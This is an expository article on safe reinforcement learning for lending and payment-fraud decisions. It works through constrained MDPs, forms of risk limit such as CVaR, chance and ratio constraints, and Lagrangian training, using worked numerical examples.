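# Safe reinforcement learning for financial decisions under risk limits

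## Lending and payment decisions as a learning problem with limits

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a sequence of decisions. The program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The action may also change the situation the program faces next. Over many repetitions, the program shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that must hold while the program learns. In finance, these are limits on credit losses, fraud or exposure, and most of them existed before anyone thought of letting a learning system make the decisions.

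In 1970, Bierman and Hausman became the first to model how much credit to offer as a sequence of decisions, according to Mee Chi So's doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, *Optimizing credit limit policy by Markov Decision Process Models*. They assumed that a borrower who failed to repay once would never get credit again. Bank One later built a system on the same mathematics to choose an interest rate and a credit limit for each cardholder.

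Murphy (2024) defines the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent (the learning program) interacts with an environment (everything else, which here means customers, fraudsters and the economy). The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions, and the aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. If the current observation contains everything from the past that affects what happens next, it is called the state, and the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action.

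### A card limit, reviewed every month

Using monthly records of 50,797 accounts at a major British lender from 2001 to 2004, So worked through the card problem. The state of an account consists of the band of its credit limit and the band of its behavioural score. The lender recalculates this score every month from repayment and usage to estimate how likely the customer is to default, usually within a year. The action is to keep the limit or raise it. The reward is the month's profit, which So approximated as 2% of the balance, or as a loss of the whole balance when an account goes bad.

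The transition probabilities come from counting how accounts moved between states from one month to the next. Among accounts with a limit above £5,500 and a score in the second-lowest of the four ordinary bands, 64% were in the same score band a month later, 11% had dropped to the one below and 23% had moved higher. Nearly all the rest had closed or fallen out of use.

Profit next year is worth less than profit now, so the sum of rewards needs a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward t months ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, so only the present month counts if γ is zero. Small differences in γ matter over long periods. A pound of profit ten years away is worth 55p with a γ of 0.995 and 30p with a γ of 0.99, the two values So tried.

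Write V(l, i) for the long-run value of an account with limit band l and score band i, and l′ and i′ for next month's bands. The best policy satisfies

V(l, i) = max over l′ ≥ l of [ r(l, i) + γ · Σ p(i′ | l, i) · V(l′, i′) ]

In this equation, the best new limit is the one that maximizes this month's profit plus the discounted expected value of the account's state next month. Applying the equation repeatedly finds the best policy if the transition probabilities are known. Reinforcement learning is used when they are unknown and the program has to learn from experience or a simulator.

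So's solution raises the credit limit for almost everyone. At a discount factor of 0.995, it moves every account with an ordinary score and a limit between £501 and £5,500 straight to the top band. This result warrants some distrust because the transition rates at high limits come from customers whom the lender had already trusted with them, and the customers whom the new policy would promote may well behave worse.

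### A payment at two checkpoints

The payment problem is much shorter. *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Step E-Commerce Payment Fraud Risk Detection* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it at the online marketplace eBay. The platform screens a transaction before sending it to the card issuer and again after the issuer's own check. At each checkpoint, the platform can pass or block the transaction. The state consists of fraud scores from existing models and a marker for the checkpoint, and the objective is the dollar value of fraud blocked minus the dollar value of good payments blocked. As a constraint, the first checkpoint must block more fraud by value than the second, because issuers penalise a platform that sends them too much fraud.

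*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, describes two consequences. The second checkpoint receives only the payments that the first one passed. A blocked payment also never gets a fraud label, because the label comes from a chargeback (the reversal of a payment that the cardholder disputes), and there is nothing to reverse.

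Discounting hardly matters over two steps so close together. The problem is sequential because the first action determines whether there is a second.

### Why a score is not yet a policy

Banks and payment firms already have supervised models that predict default or fraud. These models learn from past cases with known outcomes to estimate the outcome of a new one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning by adding an action to choose and a reward to maximise, both of which matter a great deal in credit.

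In So's figures for the top limit band, ranking the score bands by default risk, current monthly profit and long-run value gives three different orders. Average monthly profit was £109.60 in the riskiest score band and £14.62 in the safest, because safe customers tend to clear their balance and pay no interest. But of 112 monthly observations in the riskiest band, 37 turned bad the next month, with an average balance of £5,722. The count is small, so the exact rate deserves little weight. Long-run value was highest in the band just above the riskiest, at £2,098 per account, and was minus £1,943 in the riskiest.

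Two customers with the same score can also call for opposite actions. Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied limit increases at Rappi, a Latin American app company with a credit card. Their reward subtracts the provision, the money a lender sets aside for expected losses:

provision = probability of default × share of the debt lost in default × exposure

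where exposure is the balance plus a fraction of the unused limit, since people close to default tend to draw on what they have left. Suppose, with invented figures, a default probability of 4%, a loss share of 75%, a balance of 1,000 and a fraction of one half. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 3,000 lifts the exposure from 1,500 to 2,000 and the provision from 45 to 60. At 2% interest a month over three months, the increase pays for itself only if the customer's average balance grows by about 260. A customer who would borrow another 400 should get it. One who would borrow another 100 should not, and the default score is 4% for both.

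For payments, Qu and colleagues derive a reward from a minimum precision α, the share of blocked value that must be fraudulent. Blocking a payment of value w with fraud probability p then has an expected reward of w(p − α), so the firm should block whenever p exceeds α. This cut-off on a fraud score is a policy, and it may be enough for a single isolated decision.

### When the sequence matters

The one-step version of the problem is called a contextual bandit: the program sees a case, acts, collects a reward, and its action has no bearing on the cases that follow. The second payment checkpoint breaks that assumption. Take a payment of 100 with a fraud probability of 0.55 and a cut-off of 0.5 at the first checkpoint. Blocking at once is worth 5. Now suppose that the issuer's answer would move the probability to 0.9 or to 0.2, each with an even chance, and that the later cut-off is 0.6. Passing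 the payment and deciding afterwards is worth 15: half the time the firm blocks for a gain of 30, and otherwise it lets the payment go. Two separate classifiers, each with a sensible threshold, would get this wrong. (The side condition on early blocking pulls the other way, and a policy has to weigh both.)

Customers' reactions can also make one decision affect later ones. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) uses a simulator of online card payments in which the program can ask for a second proof of identity. Always asking catches more fraud but makes honest customers lose patience and complete fewer purchases.

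A delayed outcome calls for a sequential method when the lender makes further decisions before the outcome is known. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) points out that a lender learns what a loan has earned only over its term, as the customer repays, repays early or defaults. If the lender makes only one decision about the loan, it can wait for the result and credit it to that decision.

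The sequential model also has a drawback, because someone must estimate how actions change later states. When So tested whether an account's current state was enough to predict its next one, the data rejected the assumption, with a test statistic of about 2.4 million against a critical value of 498. But So kept the simple model, reasoning that almost any simplification fails such a test with this many records, and that adding history multiplies the number of states. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), on programs that send people health prompts, goes further and chooses a bandit even though earlier messages do affect later responses. It argues that estimates of delayed effects can be so noisy that ignoring them gives the better policy.

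*Managing Credit Lines and Prices for Bank One Credit Cards* reports live benchmark tests lasting more than a year in which the bank's MDP system beat its existing method, and estimates a possible gain of over $75 million a year. This evidence is inconclusive because the tests compared the system with the bank's existing method, and a good one-step profit model might have captured part of the gain.

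The program in the Rappi study goes through the card book customer by customer rather than month by month, and the state includes the running change in total provisions. But in the published formulas, the reward for each customer depends only on that customer. The best policy is therefore to raise every credit limit where the expected gain is positive, whatever the running total, and a one-step method would find it. A cap on total provisions would link these decisions, because raising one customer's limit could leave too little room to raise another's.

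### Adding the limit

The usual way to state such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to the mathematician Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Alongside the reward r, each state and action now has a cost c, which the lender counts on a separate account. For a policy π, the problem is to

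maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, E is the average over everything that could happen under π, and d is the budget. With several costs, each has its own budget. Discounting also applies to the budget, so a steady allowance of 2 million a year, at a yearly γ of 0.9, corresponds to a d of 20 million. The constraint applies to an average. There are stricter forms, some of which must hold at every decision.

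The formula does not specify when the limit must hold. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal as satisfying the constraints "during training and deployment". A method can achieve one without the other, because a program that learns by trying things on real customers can run up losses long before it settles on an acceptable policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that many methods commit significant violations in training. For the finished policy, it distinguishes methods that tolerate a small breach from methods that allow none. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues ruled out live learning because seemingly random changes to credit limits would treat customers badly and each result would take three months to arrive. They trained in a simulator instead, where a breach loses no real money, but whether the risk limit holds in service depends on how well the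 simulator matches real customers.

### A lender with two policies

In a hypothetical example, a lender chooses one of two credit limit policies each year for its whole card book. Each year has a 5% chance of a downturn, and credit losses occur only in downturns. The lender caps its expected loss at 2 million a year.

| | Cautious policy | Aggressive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings after losses | 4 million | 10 million |
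| Loss in a downturn | 20 million | 100 million |
| Expected loss per year | 1 million | 5 million |

Without the limit, this is a bandit with two actions. The learner estimates the average reward of each and picks the aggressive policy because it earns 10 million, compared with 4 million for the other. Discounting scales both figures equally, so it doesn't change the choice. The earnings are already net of losses, but a loss of 100 million one year in twenty lowers the average by 5 million, and higher income in the other years more than covers that. The reward does not reflect whether the lender could survive the bad year.

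The limit rules out the aggressive policy and allows the cautious one. It also allows some mixtures of the two, because a CMDP permits policies that choose at random, and the best policy may need to do so. Running the aggressive policy with a probability of one quarter each year, and the cautious one otherwise, brings the expected loss to exactly 2 million and earnings to 5.5 million.

With the same figures, a learner can exceed the limit while it learns, even if it ends up choosing the cautious policy for good. If it tries the two policies in alternate years on the real card book, its expected loss during learning averages 3 million a year, which is over the limit. The breach may not appear in the accounts, because ten years pass without a downturn about 60% of the time, and the recorded loss in such a decade is zero under either policy.

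This lender must first write the limit as a constraint that captures the outcomes it fears, then train a policy under that constraint. Next, it places a shield, a component that blocks or changes unsafe actions, between the trained policy and the customers. It then tests the shielded policy on past decisions before releasing it, and has someone monitor the losses after release.

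## Writing a risk limit as a constraint

The lender's cap on expected loss permits the aggressive policy in one year out of four. If a downturn arrives in one of those years, the lender loses 100 million, as much as it would have lost with no cap. The cap works if its purpose is to keep average losses within what interest income can cover, but keeping the lender solvent requires a different constraint.

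*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common formulas and writes each as a requirement that some function of the policy not exceed zero. The formulas differ in what that function measures. As before, let c(sₜ, aₜ) be the cost of one step, and let C be the sum of these costs over the period that the limit covers, such as a year.

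### Averages, guarantees and tails

In this notation, the CMDP's limit on the average, known as an expected-cost constraint, is

E[C] ≤ d

A limit on expected total cost suits budgets, such as a yearly allowance for provisions or fraud losses. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to its having the same structure as the reward. Both are expected sums, so a designer can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and still have an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The designer must also decide whether to discount the cost. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) discount the reward but not the cost. That suits an annual limit, because a pound lost in December counts as much in the year's accounts as a pound lost in January.

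A per-decision constraint must hold at every step, with certainty:

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d for every t

A per-decision constraint suits a maximum credit limit per customer or an investment fund's cap on any single holding. The threshold may change over time, which Wachi and colleagues compare to a speed limit that varies along a road. The quantity being limited must be known when the program acts. A lender knows the credit limit it is about to grant, but not whether the customer will default. The rule "never lose more than 5,000 on one customer" therefore has to be rewritten as "never have more than 5,000 at stake with one customer" before it can work as a per-decision constraint.

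A weaker version limits the expected cost of each step, E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dₜ. This prevents a policy from concentrating a year's losses in one month, but it still limits only the average loss for each month.

A designer can also require the total cost C to stay at or below d in every possible outcome. Jiang and colleagues point out that a policy can satisfy such a limit only if it takes account of the cost so far. A loan that is harmless when the lender has used 1 million of its budget may be forbidden when it has used 19 million. The state therefore has to include the running total.

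A chance constraint is a limit on how often the total may exceed some level K:

P(C > K) ≤ δ

Solvency limits often cap the probability of a large loss, for instance by requiring that losses exceed spare capital in at most one year in a hundred. Risk managers call this a value-at-risk limit. When the limit covers several months and the lender wants a small probability of any breach at all, Wachi and colleagues call it a joint chance constraint and describe it as hard to solve directly. The lender can instead limit the expected number of breaches, because the probability of at least one breach is never larger than that number. Keeping the expected number of months with a breach below 0.01 therefore guarantees at most a 1% chance of having any.

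The substitute can be far too strict, though. Suppose breaches occur only in a crisis that has a 1% probability and causes a breach in each of its ten months. The chance of any breach is 1%, which is allowed, but the expected number of months with a breach is 0.1, ten times the substitute's budget. Credit losses tend to arrive in clusters, so a lender using the substitute could easily reject a policy that meets its real limit.

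Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst stated share q of outcomes. It has a convenient formula:

CVaR(C) = min over η of [ η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / q ] ≤ d

The best η is a loss level that separates the worst share q from the rest, and the other term is the average excess over that level within the tail. Much of the work on training under CVaR also starts from this formula. A CVaR constraint suits limits on severe losses, where the size of a bad year matters as well as its frequency. Wachi and colleagues also consider a limit on variance useful in finance, because of its link to the Sharpe ratio, the ratio of expected profit to its standard deviation. But an unusually good year raises the variance just as a bad one does, so a variance limit also restricts large gains.

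### What each form costs the lender

We can now calculate how much each form of the constraint costs the two-policy lender in expected earnings. Each year the lender randomly draws one policy for its whole card book, picking the aggressive one with probability p. Expected earnings, in millions, are 4 + 6p, so the lender wants p as high as the limit permits.

| Limit | Condition on p | Largest p | Expected earnings |
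|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of at most 2 million | 1 + 4p ≤ 2 | 0.25 | 5.5 million |
| At most a 1% chance of losing over 50 million | 0.05p ≤ 0.01 | 0.20 | 5.2 million |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years of at most 30 million | 20 + 80p ≤ 30 | 0.125 | 4.75 million |
| No loss over 50 million, ever | p = 0 | 0 | 4 million |

The chance condition follows because the lender loses over 50 million only if a downturn (probability 5%) coincides with the aggressive policy (probability p). CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, which are exactly the downturns, so it equals 20 million plus 80 million times p.

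The rows fall in this order only because of these particular thresholds. If the risk committee averaged over the worst 10% of years instead, half of those years would have no loss. The same 30 million limit would then allow p = 0.5 and earnings of 7 million, well above what the cap on expected loss allows. The choice of q therefore deserves as much debate as the amount in millions, although it looks like a technical setting.

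The term "CVaR constraint" can also refer to different formulas. Jiang and colleagues use it for a limit on the expected excess over a fixed level, E[max(C − K, 0)] ≤ β. With K at 50 million, the aggressive policy has an expected excess of 2.5 million, since it exceeds K by 50 million one year in twenty. Its CVaR over the worst 5% is 100 million. If the risk committee approves "CVaR of at most 30 million" and a programmer enters 30 million as β, the aggressive policy easily passes. A quick way to catch this error is to run the finished code on a policy that the committee would certainly reject.

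The lender could instead put a quarter of its accounts on the aggressive policy and the rest on the cautious one, rather than drawing one policy for everybody. If earnings and losses scale with the number of accounts, expected earnings are again 5.5 million and the expected loss is again 2 million. But every downturn now costs the same 40 million (three quarters of 20 million plus one quarter of 100 million).

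| Limit | One draw a year, p = 0.25 | A quarter of the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of at most 2 million | 2 million: met | 2 million: met |
| At most a 1% chance of losing over 50 million | 1.25%: breached | 0%: met |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of at most 30 million | 40 million: breached | 40 million: breached |
| No loss over 50 million, ever | Breached | Met |

Splitting the book changes whether the chance constraint and the ban are met. CVaR stays the same only because the tail happens to coincide with the downturns. Over the worst 1% of years, it would be 100 million for the yearly draw and 40 million for the split book.

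A constrained Markov decision process whose only action is "choose this year's policy" cannot split accounts between policies. If the action is a choice for each account, and the program separately assigns each one to the aggressive policy with probability one quarter, very close to a quarter of the accounts in a large book will be on that policy. Both designs count as a randomised policy with p = 0.25, so a description of the system should state whether each draw applies to one account or the whole book.

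If the lender can split its lending between policies, it can raise the aggressive share to 37.5% before a downturn costs it 50 million. It then earns 6.25 million under the ban, more than under the cap on expected loss. When the lender drew one policy a year, the ban reduced its earnings more than any other limit.

The chance constraint alone permits a worse plan, in which the lender puts the whole book on the aggressive policy one year in five and holds the share at 37.5% in the other four. The probability of losing over 50 million is exactly 1%, and expected earnings reach 7 million, but the large loss, when it occurs, is 100 million. The constraint counts a loss of 51 million and a loss of 100 million equally as one breach, so a lender maximising earnings has an incentive to use the permitted breaches on the most profitable and most dangerous policy available. Adding a CVaR limit removes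 that incentive.

A breach of a chance constraint or a tail-average limit can go undetected in a decade of loss records as easily as a breach of the cap on expected loss. Checking either limit therefore depends mainly on a model of downturns, and the check is only as reliable as that model.

### Ratios and rolling windows

Many official limits are ratios, including one that British mortgage lenders worked under for years. The PRA (the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor) described the rule as capping loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income at 15% of a lender's new residential mortgages in a year.

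A ratio of two sums does not fit the CMDP directly, because the cost there is a single sum. Multiplying through by the denominator solves this. Let h be 1 for a high loan-to-income loan and 0 for any other. The share of such loans is at most 15% exactly when

Σ (h − 0.15) ≤ 0

Each high loan-to-income mortgage then has a constraint cost of 0.85, and every other mortgage has a constraint cost of minus 0.15. A lender must therefore write nearly six other mortgages for each high loan-to-income mortgage to stay within the limit.

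The same step works for payments, where the limits that platforms face are often on fraud relative to sales. Suppose, with an invented threshold, that fraud may be at most 0.1% of approved value. With F for the value of approved fraud and V for all approved value, the constraint is

E[F − 0.001 · V] ≤ 0

Approving a payment of value w with fraud probability f has an expected cost of w(f − 0.001), and blocking it costs nothing. Approving a payment of 200 with a fraud probability of 0.3% uses 0.40 of the allowance, while approving a payment of the same value with a probability of 0.02% adds 0.16 to it. The minimum precision in eBay's payment problem is also a ratio limit and can be rewritten as a sum in the same way.

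A policy can satisfy this constraint without reducing fraud. On approved payments of 100 million, the limit permits 100,000 of fraud. If the firm adds 20 million of payments that carry almost no risk, the limit rises to 120,000, and the policy may let through another 20,000 of fraud among the original customers. The program could do this without anyone intending it, for instance by approving every small subscription renewal and then approving more risky electronics orders. The ratio would stay flat throughout, so the firm should plot F and V separately, and by type of payment. A second constraint on the amount of fraud, E[F] ≤ 100,000, prevents this, though a growing firm will need to revise it. Separate ratio limits for each type of payment also help, because safe renewals then no longer raise the limit for risky orders.

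The linear version also applies only to expected totals, whereas an outsider usually looks at one month at a time. Suppose two kinds of month are equally likely. In a quiet month, the firm approves 10 million with 30,000 of fraud, a ratio of 0.3%. In a busy month, it approves 190 million with 170,000 of fraud, a ratio of just under 0.09%. Expected fraud is 100,000 on an expected value of 100 million, so the constraint holds exactly, yet the ratio is three times the limit in half of all months. If the firm pays a penalty for each bad month, it needs a chance constraint, which limits the probability that F − 0.001 · V is positive in a given month.

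The linear cost can also be negative, which some methods do not allow. Wachi and colleagues assume costs between 0 and 1 and say their theory depends on costs not being negative. Jiang and colleagues make a similar assumption, but note that a designer can add a constant to every cost and raise the budget to match. This works if the number of steps is fixed. It is harder when each approved or blocked payment is a step, because the right budget then depends on how many payments arrive, which nobody knows in advance.

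A rolling window adds memory to the ratio. If hₖ is now the number of high loan-to-income mortgages in quarter k and nₖ the number of all new mortgages, a limit over four quarters is

Σ (hₖ − 0.15 · nₖ) ≤ 0, summed over the latest four quarters, at the end of every quarter

A window that restarts each January is easier to get round than a rolling one. Suppose a 15% limit applies to a lender that writes 2,000 mortgages a quarter, which allows it 1,200 high loan-to-income mortgages a year. It could write all 1,200 in the last quarter of one year and another 1,200 in the first quarter of the next. Each calendar year would come out at 15%, but the four quarters starting with that last quarter could reach 30%, which a rolling window would not allow.

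A rolling limit can force a sudden cut in lending when a quarter with few high loan-to-income mortgages drops out of the window. Suppose the same lender wrote 100, 320, 380 and 400 of these mortgages in the past four quarters. That is 1,200 out of 8,000, exactly at the limit. Next quarter the 100 drops out, so the lender has room for only 100 more and must cut from 400 to 100 at once. The current ratio alone doesn't show that this cut is coming, so the policy's state must include the counts for each quarter still in the window.

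The learning program probably also needs data on the mortgages in the pipeline. In a worked example from the PRA (2026), part of a consultation on replacing the rule, an imaginary lender's share of high loan-to-income lending peaks at 17.5% and then falls while supervisors expect restraint. Supervisors withdraw that expectation in the ninth quarter, when the share is 16.3%. The share still falls to 16.1% in the tenth quarter, because the lender cannot influence that quarter's lending so soon, and it rises to 16.5% only in the eleventh. A learning program that did not account for this lag would treat its actions as having no effect, adjust further, and overshoot.

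### A limit that belongs to the whole market

The British rule has since changed and is now much harder to write as a constraint for one lender. Individual lenders may now go above 15%, while the authorities aim to keep the total across lenders consistent with 15%, according to *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2026), published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the mortgage lenders outside the PRA's remit. The Financial Policy Committee is the Bank of England body responsible for the stability of the financial system. The two regulators calculate the total every quarter, and the PRA publishes it. Landlord Knowledge's *FCA and PRA scrap 15% high-LTI cap from 28 October* (2026), a trade-press report, states that the new regime took effect on 28 October and describes the measure as a rolling four-quarter one.

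No single lender's policy determines that aggregate. According to the PRA (2026), the lenders within the scope of the limit issue an average of about 850,000 new residential mortgages a year, and about 76,000 of them are high loan-to-income, which is roughly 9%. A lender with 10,000 new mortgages a year that doubled its own share from 15% to 30% would move the market figure by less than 0.2 percentage points. If the market limit were the only constraint in that lender's program, it would barely restrict how much high loan-to-income lending the lender did. Many lenders with the same program could together break the limit, and each would see a comfortable margin until the published figure moved.

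The lender therefore needs its own threshold. It also needs to be able to change that threshold quickly, because the FCA says it will monitor how firms follow any temporary supplemental guidance. A time-varying limit of the kind Wachi and colleagues describe suits this need. The lender's own share must stay below dₜ, an input that staff can lower when the regulators ask for restraint.

### Checks before training

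The standard theory assumes that some policy meets all the limits. Kushwaha and colleagues state this assumption when they define the CMDP, but for a real lender somebody has to verify it. Limits that look reasonable separately can be impossible to meet together. Suppose the two-policy lender, drawing one policy a year, must earn at least 5 million on average and keep its CVaR over the worst 5% at 30 million or less. The earnings target requires p to be at least one sixth, but at one sixth the CVaR is already 33.3 million. Training longer will not help, and the program's penalties will determine which compromise it reaches.

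For a small problem with known transition probabilities and limits on expected cost, it is possible to test exactly whether any policy meets every limit. Kushwaha and colleagues describe how to rewrite the CMDP as a linear program, an optimisation problem in which every formula is a weighted sum of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are x(s, a), the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. Expected reward is the sum of x(s, a) · r(s, a), and each expected cost is a similar sum. Further equations make the shares consistent with the transition probabilities, so that a policy cannot spend time in a state it cannot reach. A standard solver either finds shares that satisfy every limit or establishes that none exist.

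If the shares add up to one, the discounted budget must be multiplied by 1 − γ. At a yearly γ of 0.9, the lender's discounted budget of 20 million enters the program as 2 million.

Most card books and payment systems have too many states for this. A rougher test is to ignore profit and train a policy only to minimize one cost. If that policy still exceeds the budget, the limit probably can't be met, although the training may have failed instead. Training a policy to minimize the largest overshoot across all the limits tests whether they can be met together. The simulator should include a downturn, since almost any set of loss limits looks achievable in good years.

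Each threshold also needs someone with the authority to change it. For high loan-to-income lending, the Financial Policy Committee sets the 15% limit, while in the PRA's example the imaginary lender can adjust its lending according to its own risk appetite. Governments can press for change without setting a number. Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) describes a letter in which the British finance minister asked the committee to consider how its framework could improve access to home ownership, and notes that the letter recommended a direction without announcing a new limit.

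The definition behind a threshold can also change. The Business Times' *Bank of England may raise high-risk mortgage threshold*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the committee is examining a cut-off of five times income instead of 4.5. Under that change, a borrower who earns 40,000 and wants 188,000, or 4.7 times income, would no longer count towards the 15%. A policy trained on the old definition would keep turning such borrowers away unnecessarily to stay within the limit. The program should read the cut-off from a dated setting with a named owner, and staff should retest the policy whenever the setting changes.

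Some thresholds, such as the 50 million, the 1% and the worst 5% in the two-policy example, are not set by a regulator. In practice, whoever writes the code may choose them. These figures determine how much risk the lender takes, so the people who answer for its losses should set them.

Finally, a policy can reach a point where no available action satisfies the limit, even though it complied at every earlier step. For example, the mortgage lender made 320, 380 and 400 high loan-to-income loans in the last three quarters, a total of 1,100. If demand then halves to 1,000 new mortgages, the four-quarter total is 7,000, and 15% of that is only 1,050. The lender breaches the limit even if it refuses every high loan-to-income applicant. It could comply only by writing at least 334 more ordinary mortgages than customers are asking for, which in a falling market means relaxing some other standard.

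Kushwaha and colleagues mention a common way to handle hard limits, which is to treat any violation as a move into a failure state with a heavy penalty and no exit. This makes sense for a drone that has crashed, but a lender that breaches a ratio is open again the next morning, and this kind of training includes no examples of getting back under the limit. Wachi and colleagues mention an approach by Moldovan and Abbeel that is closer to what a lender needs. It requires the agent to always be able to return to its safe starting state. In the mortgage example, that would mean keeping enough room in the window to survive a fall in demand.

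Even so, the lender should choose the fallback before training and record it with the limit. For example, the lender might stop all new high loan-to-income lending, keep ordinary lending standards unchanged, accept the smallest breach that results and notify the owner of the threshold the same day. Without such a rule, the program may learn to make the 334 extra mortgages.

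## Training with Lagrange multipliers

A simple way to train under a cost limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every unit of cost. Suppose the two-policy lender subtracts 1 from the reward for each pound of expected credit loss. The cautious policy then scores 4 − 1 = 3 million and the aggressive one 10 − 5 = 5 million, so the program picks the aggressive policy and breaks the cap of 2 million. At a penalty of 2, the scores are 2 million and zero, and the program picks the cautious policy. The choice switches at a penalty of 1.5, where the two scores are equal.

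This calculation doesn't include the cap, so someone has to find a penalty that produces a policy within it, and the right penalty changes with the business. If the aggressive policy began to earn 12 million, the penalty at which the choice switches would rise to 2. A fixed penalty of 1.8 would then select the aggressive policy instead of the cautious one. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, warn that tuning such penalties can be as hard as the learning problem, because a penalty's size has no simple relation to the cost of the resulting policy.

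A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty that the training procedure raises while the cost is above its limit and lowers while the cost is below it. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compares fixed penalties with learned multipliers. Small fixed penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 led to high violation costs, while the learned multipliers rose during training and gave the lowest rate of violations. As is typical of the method, the program broke the temperature limits early on and kept within them later.

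### From the constraint to a price

Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost and d for the budget. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The constrained problem is equivalent to a game in which one player chooses the policy to maximize L, and an opponent then chooses the multiplier λ to minimize it. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, and L equals the reward. The first player therefore does best with the highest-earning policy that meets the limit.

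Training reverses the order. It fixes λ, finds the best policy for that λ, and then adjusts λ. With λ fixed, the term λ · d is a constant, so the policy step is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an adjusted reward:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · c(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

The multiplier step moves λ in the direction that lowers L. Since L changes by −(C(π) − d) for each unit of λ, the update is

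λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C(π) − d))

where η is the step size. A policy 3 million over budget raises the multiplier by 3η, and one with 1 million to spare lowers it by η.

At the solution, the multiplier also measures the value of loosening the limit. Raising the two-policy lender's cap from 2 to 3 million lets it use the aggressive policy half the time instead of a quarter of the time, which lifts expected earnings from 5.5 to 7 million. Each extra million of permitted loss therefore adds 1.5 million in expected earnings, which matches the multiplier of 1.5 at which the two policies tie. A risk committee can use that figure when it reviews the cap.

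### PPO-Lagrangian

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. PPO-Lagrangian (PPO-Lag) adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The program runs its current policy in a simulator and records the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Two further networks estimate the long-run reward and the long-run cost from each state. From these, the program calculates two advantages for each action it took: how much more reward the action brought than the policy's average in that state, and how much more cost.
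3. It combines them into one number, the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. Many implementations divide the result by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't cause violent changes in the policy.
4. It makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO clips this update: once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20%, moving it further in the same direction earns no extra credit.
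5. It compares the average cost in the batch with the budget and updates λ.

Suppose raising a customer's credit limit has a reward advantage of 30 and a cost advantage of 10. With λ at 1.5, the combined advantage is 15, and the program will raise such limits more often. With λ at 4, the combined advantage is −10, and the program will raise them less often, even though its information about the customer is the same.

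The theory behind the method assumes that the policy adapts much faster than the multiplier λ, so each policy step can treat λ as fixed. In practice, the program makes a limited number of policy updates and then changes λ, even if the policy has not yet adapted to the current value.

Step 5 also relies on a measured cost, which can be badly wrong when losses are rare. If the lender's simulator produces batches of 20 years and a downturn has a 5% chance each year, about 36% of batches contain no downturn. In those batches, the aggressive policy shows no losses, so the multiplier falls when it should rise. The lender can avoid this by simulating downturn years and normal years separately and weighting the downturns at 5%.

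### Why the lender's multiplier keeps moving

In the two-policy lender example, suppose the multiplier λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.2, and money is measured in millions. Each round, the program picks the policy with the higher Lagrangian, which is 4 + λ for the cautious policy and 10 − 3λ for the aggressive one. Choosing the aggressive policy raises λ by 0.6, and choosing the cautious one lowers it by 0.2.

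| Round | Multiplier | Cautious | Aggressive | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | Aggressive |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 8.2 | Aggressive |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6.4 | Aggressive |
| 4 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 4.6 | Cautious |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 | Cautious |
| 6 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 | Aggressive |
| 7 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | Cautious |
| 8 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 4.6 | Cautious |
| 9 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 | Cautious |
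| 10 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 | Aggressive |

From round 7, the multiplier repeats the cycle 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, with three cautious rounds to every aggressive one. Over a full cycle, the average expected loss is exactly 2 million and average earnings are 5.5 million, the same as for the best policy under the cap, but no single round produces that policy. If the lender stops training at an arbitrary round in the cycle, it has a one in four chance of keeping a policy with an expected loss of 5 million a year.

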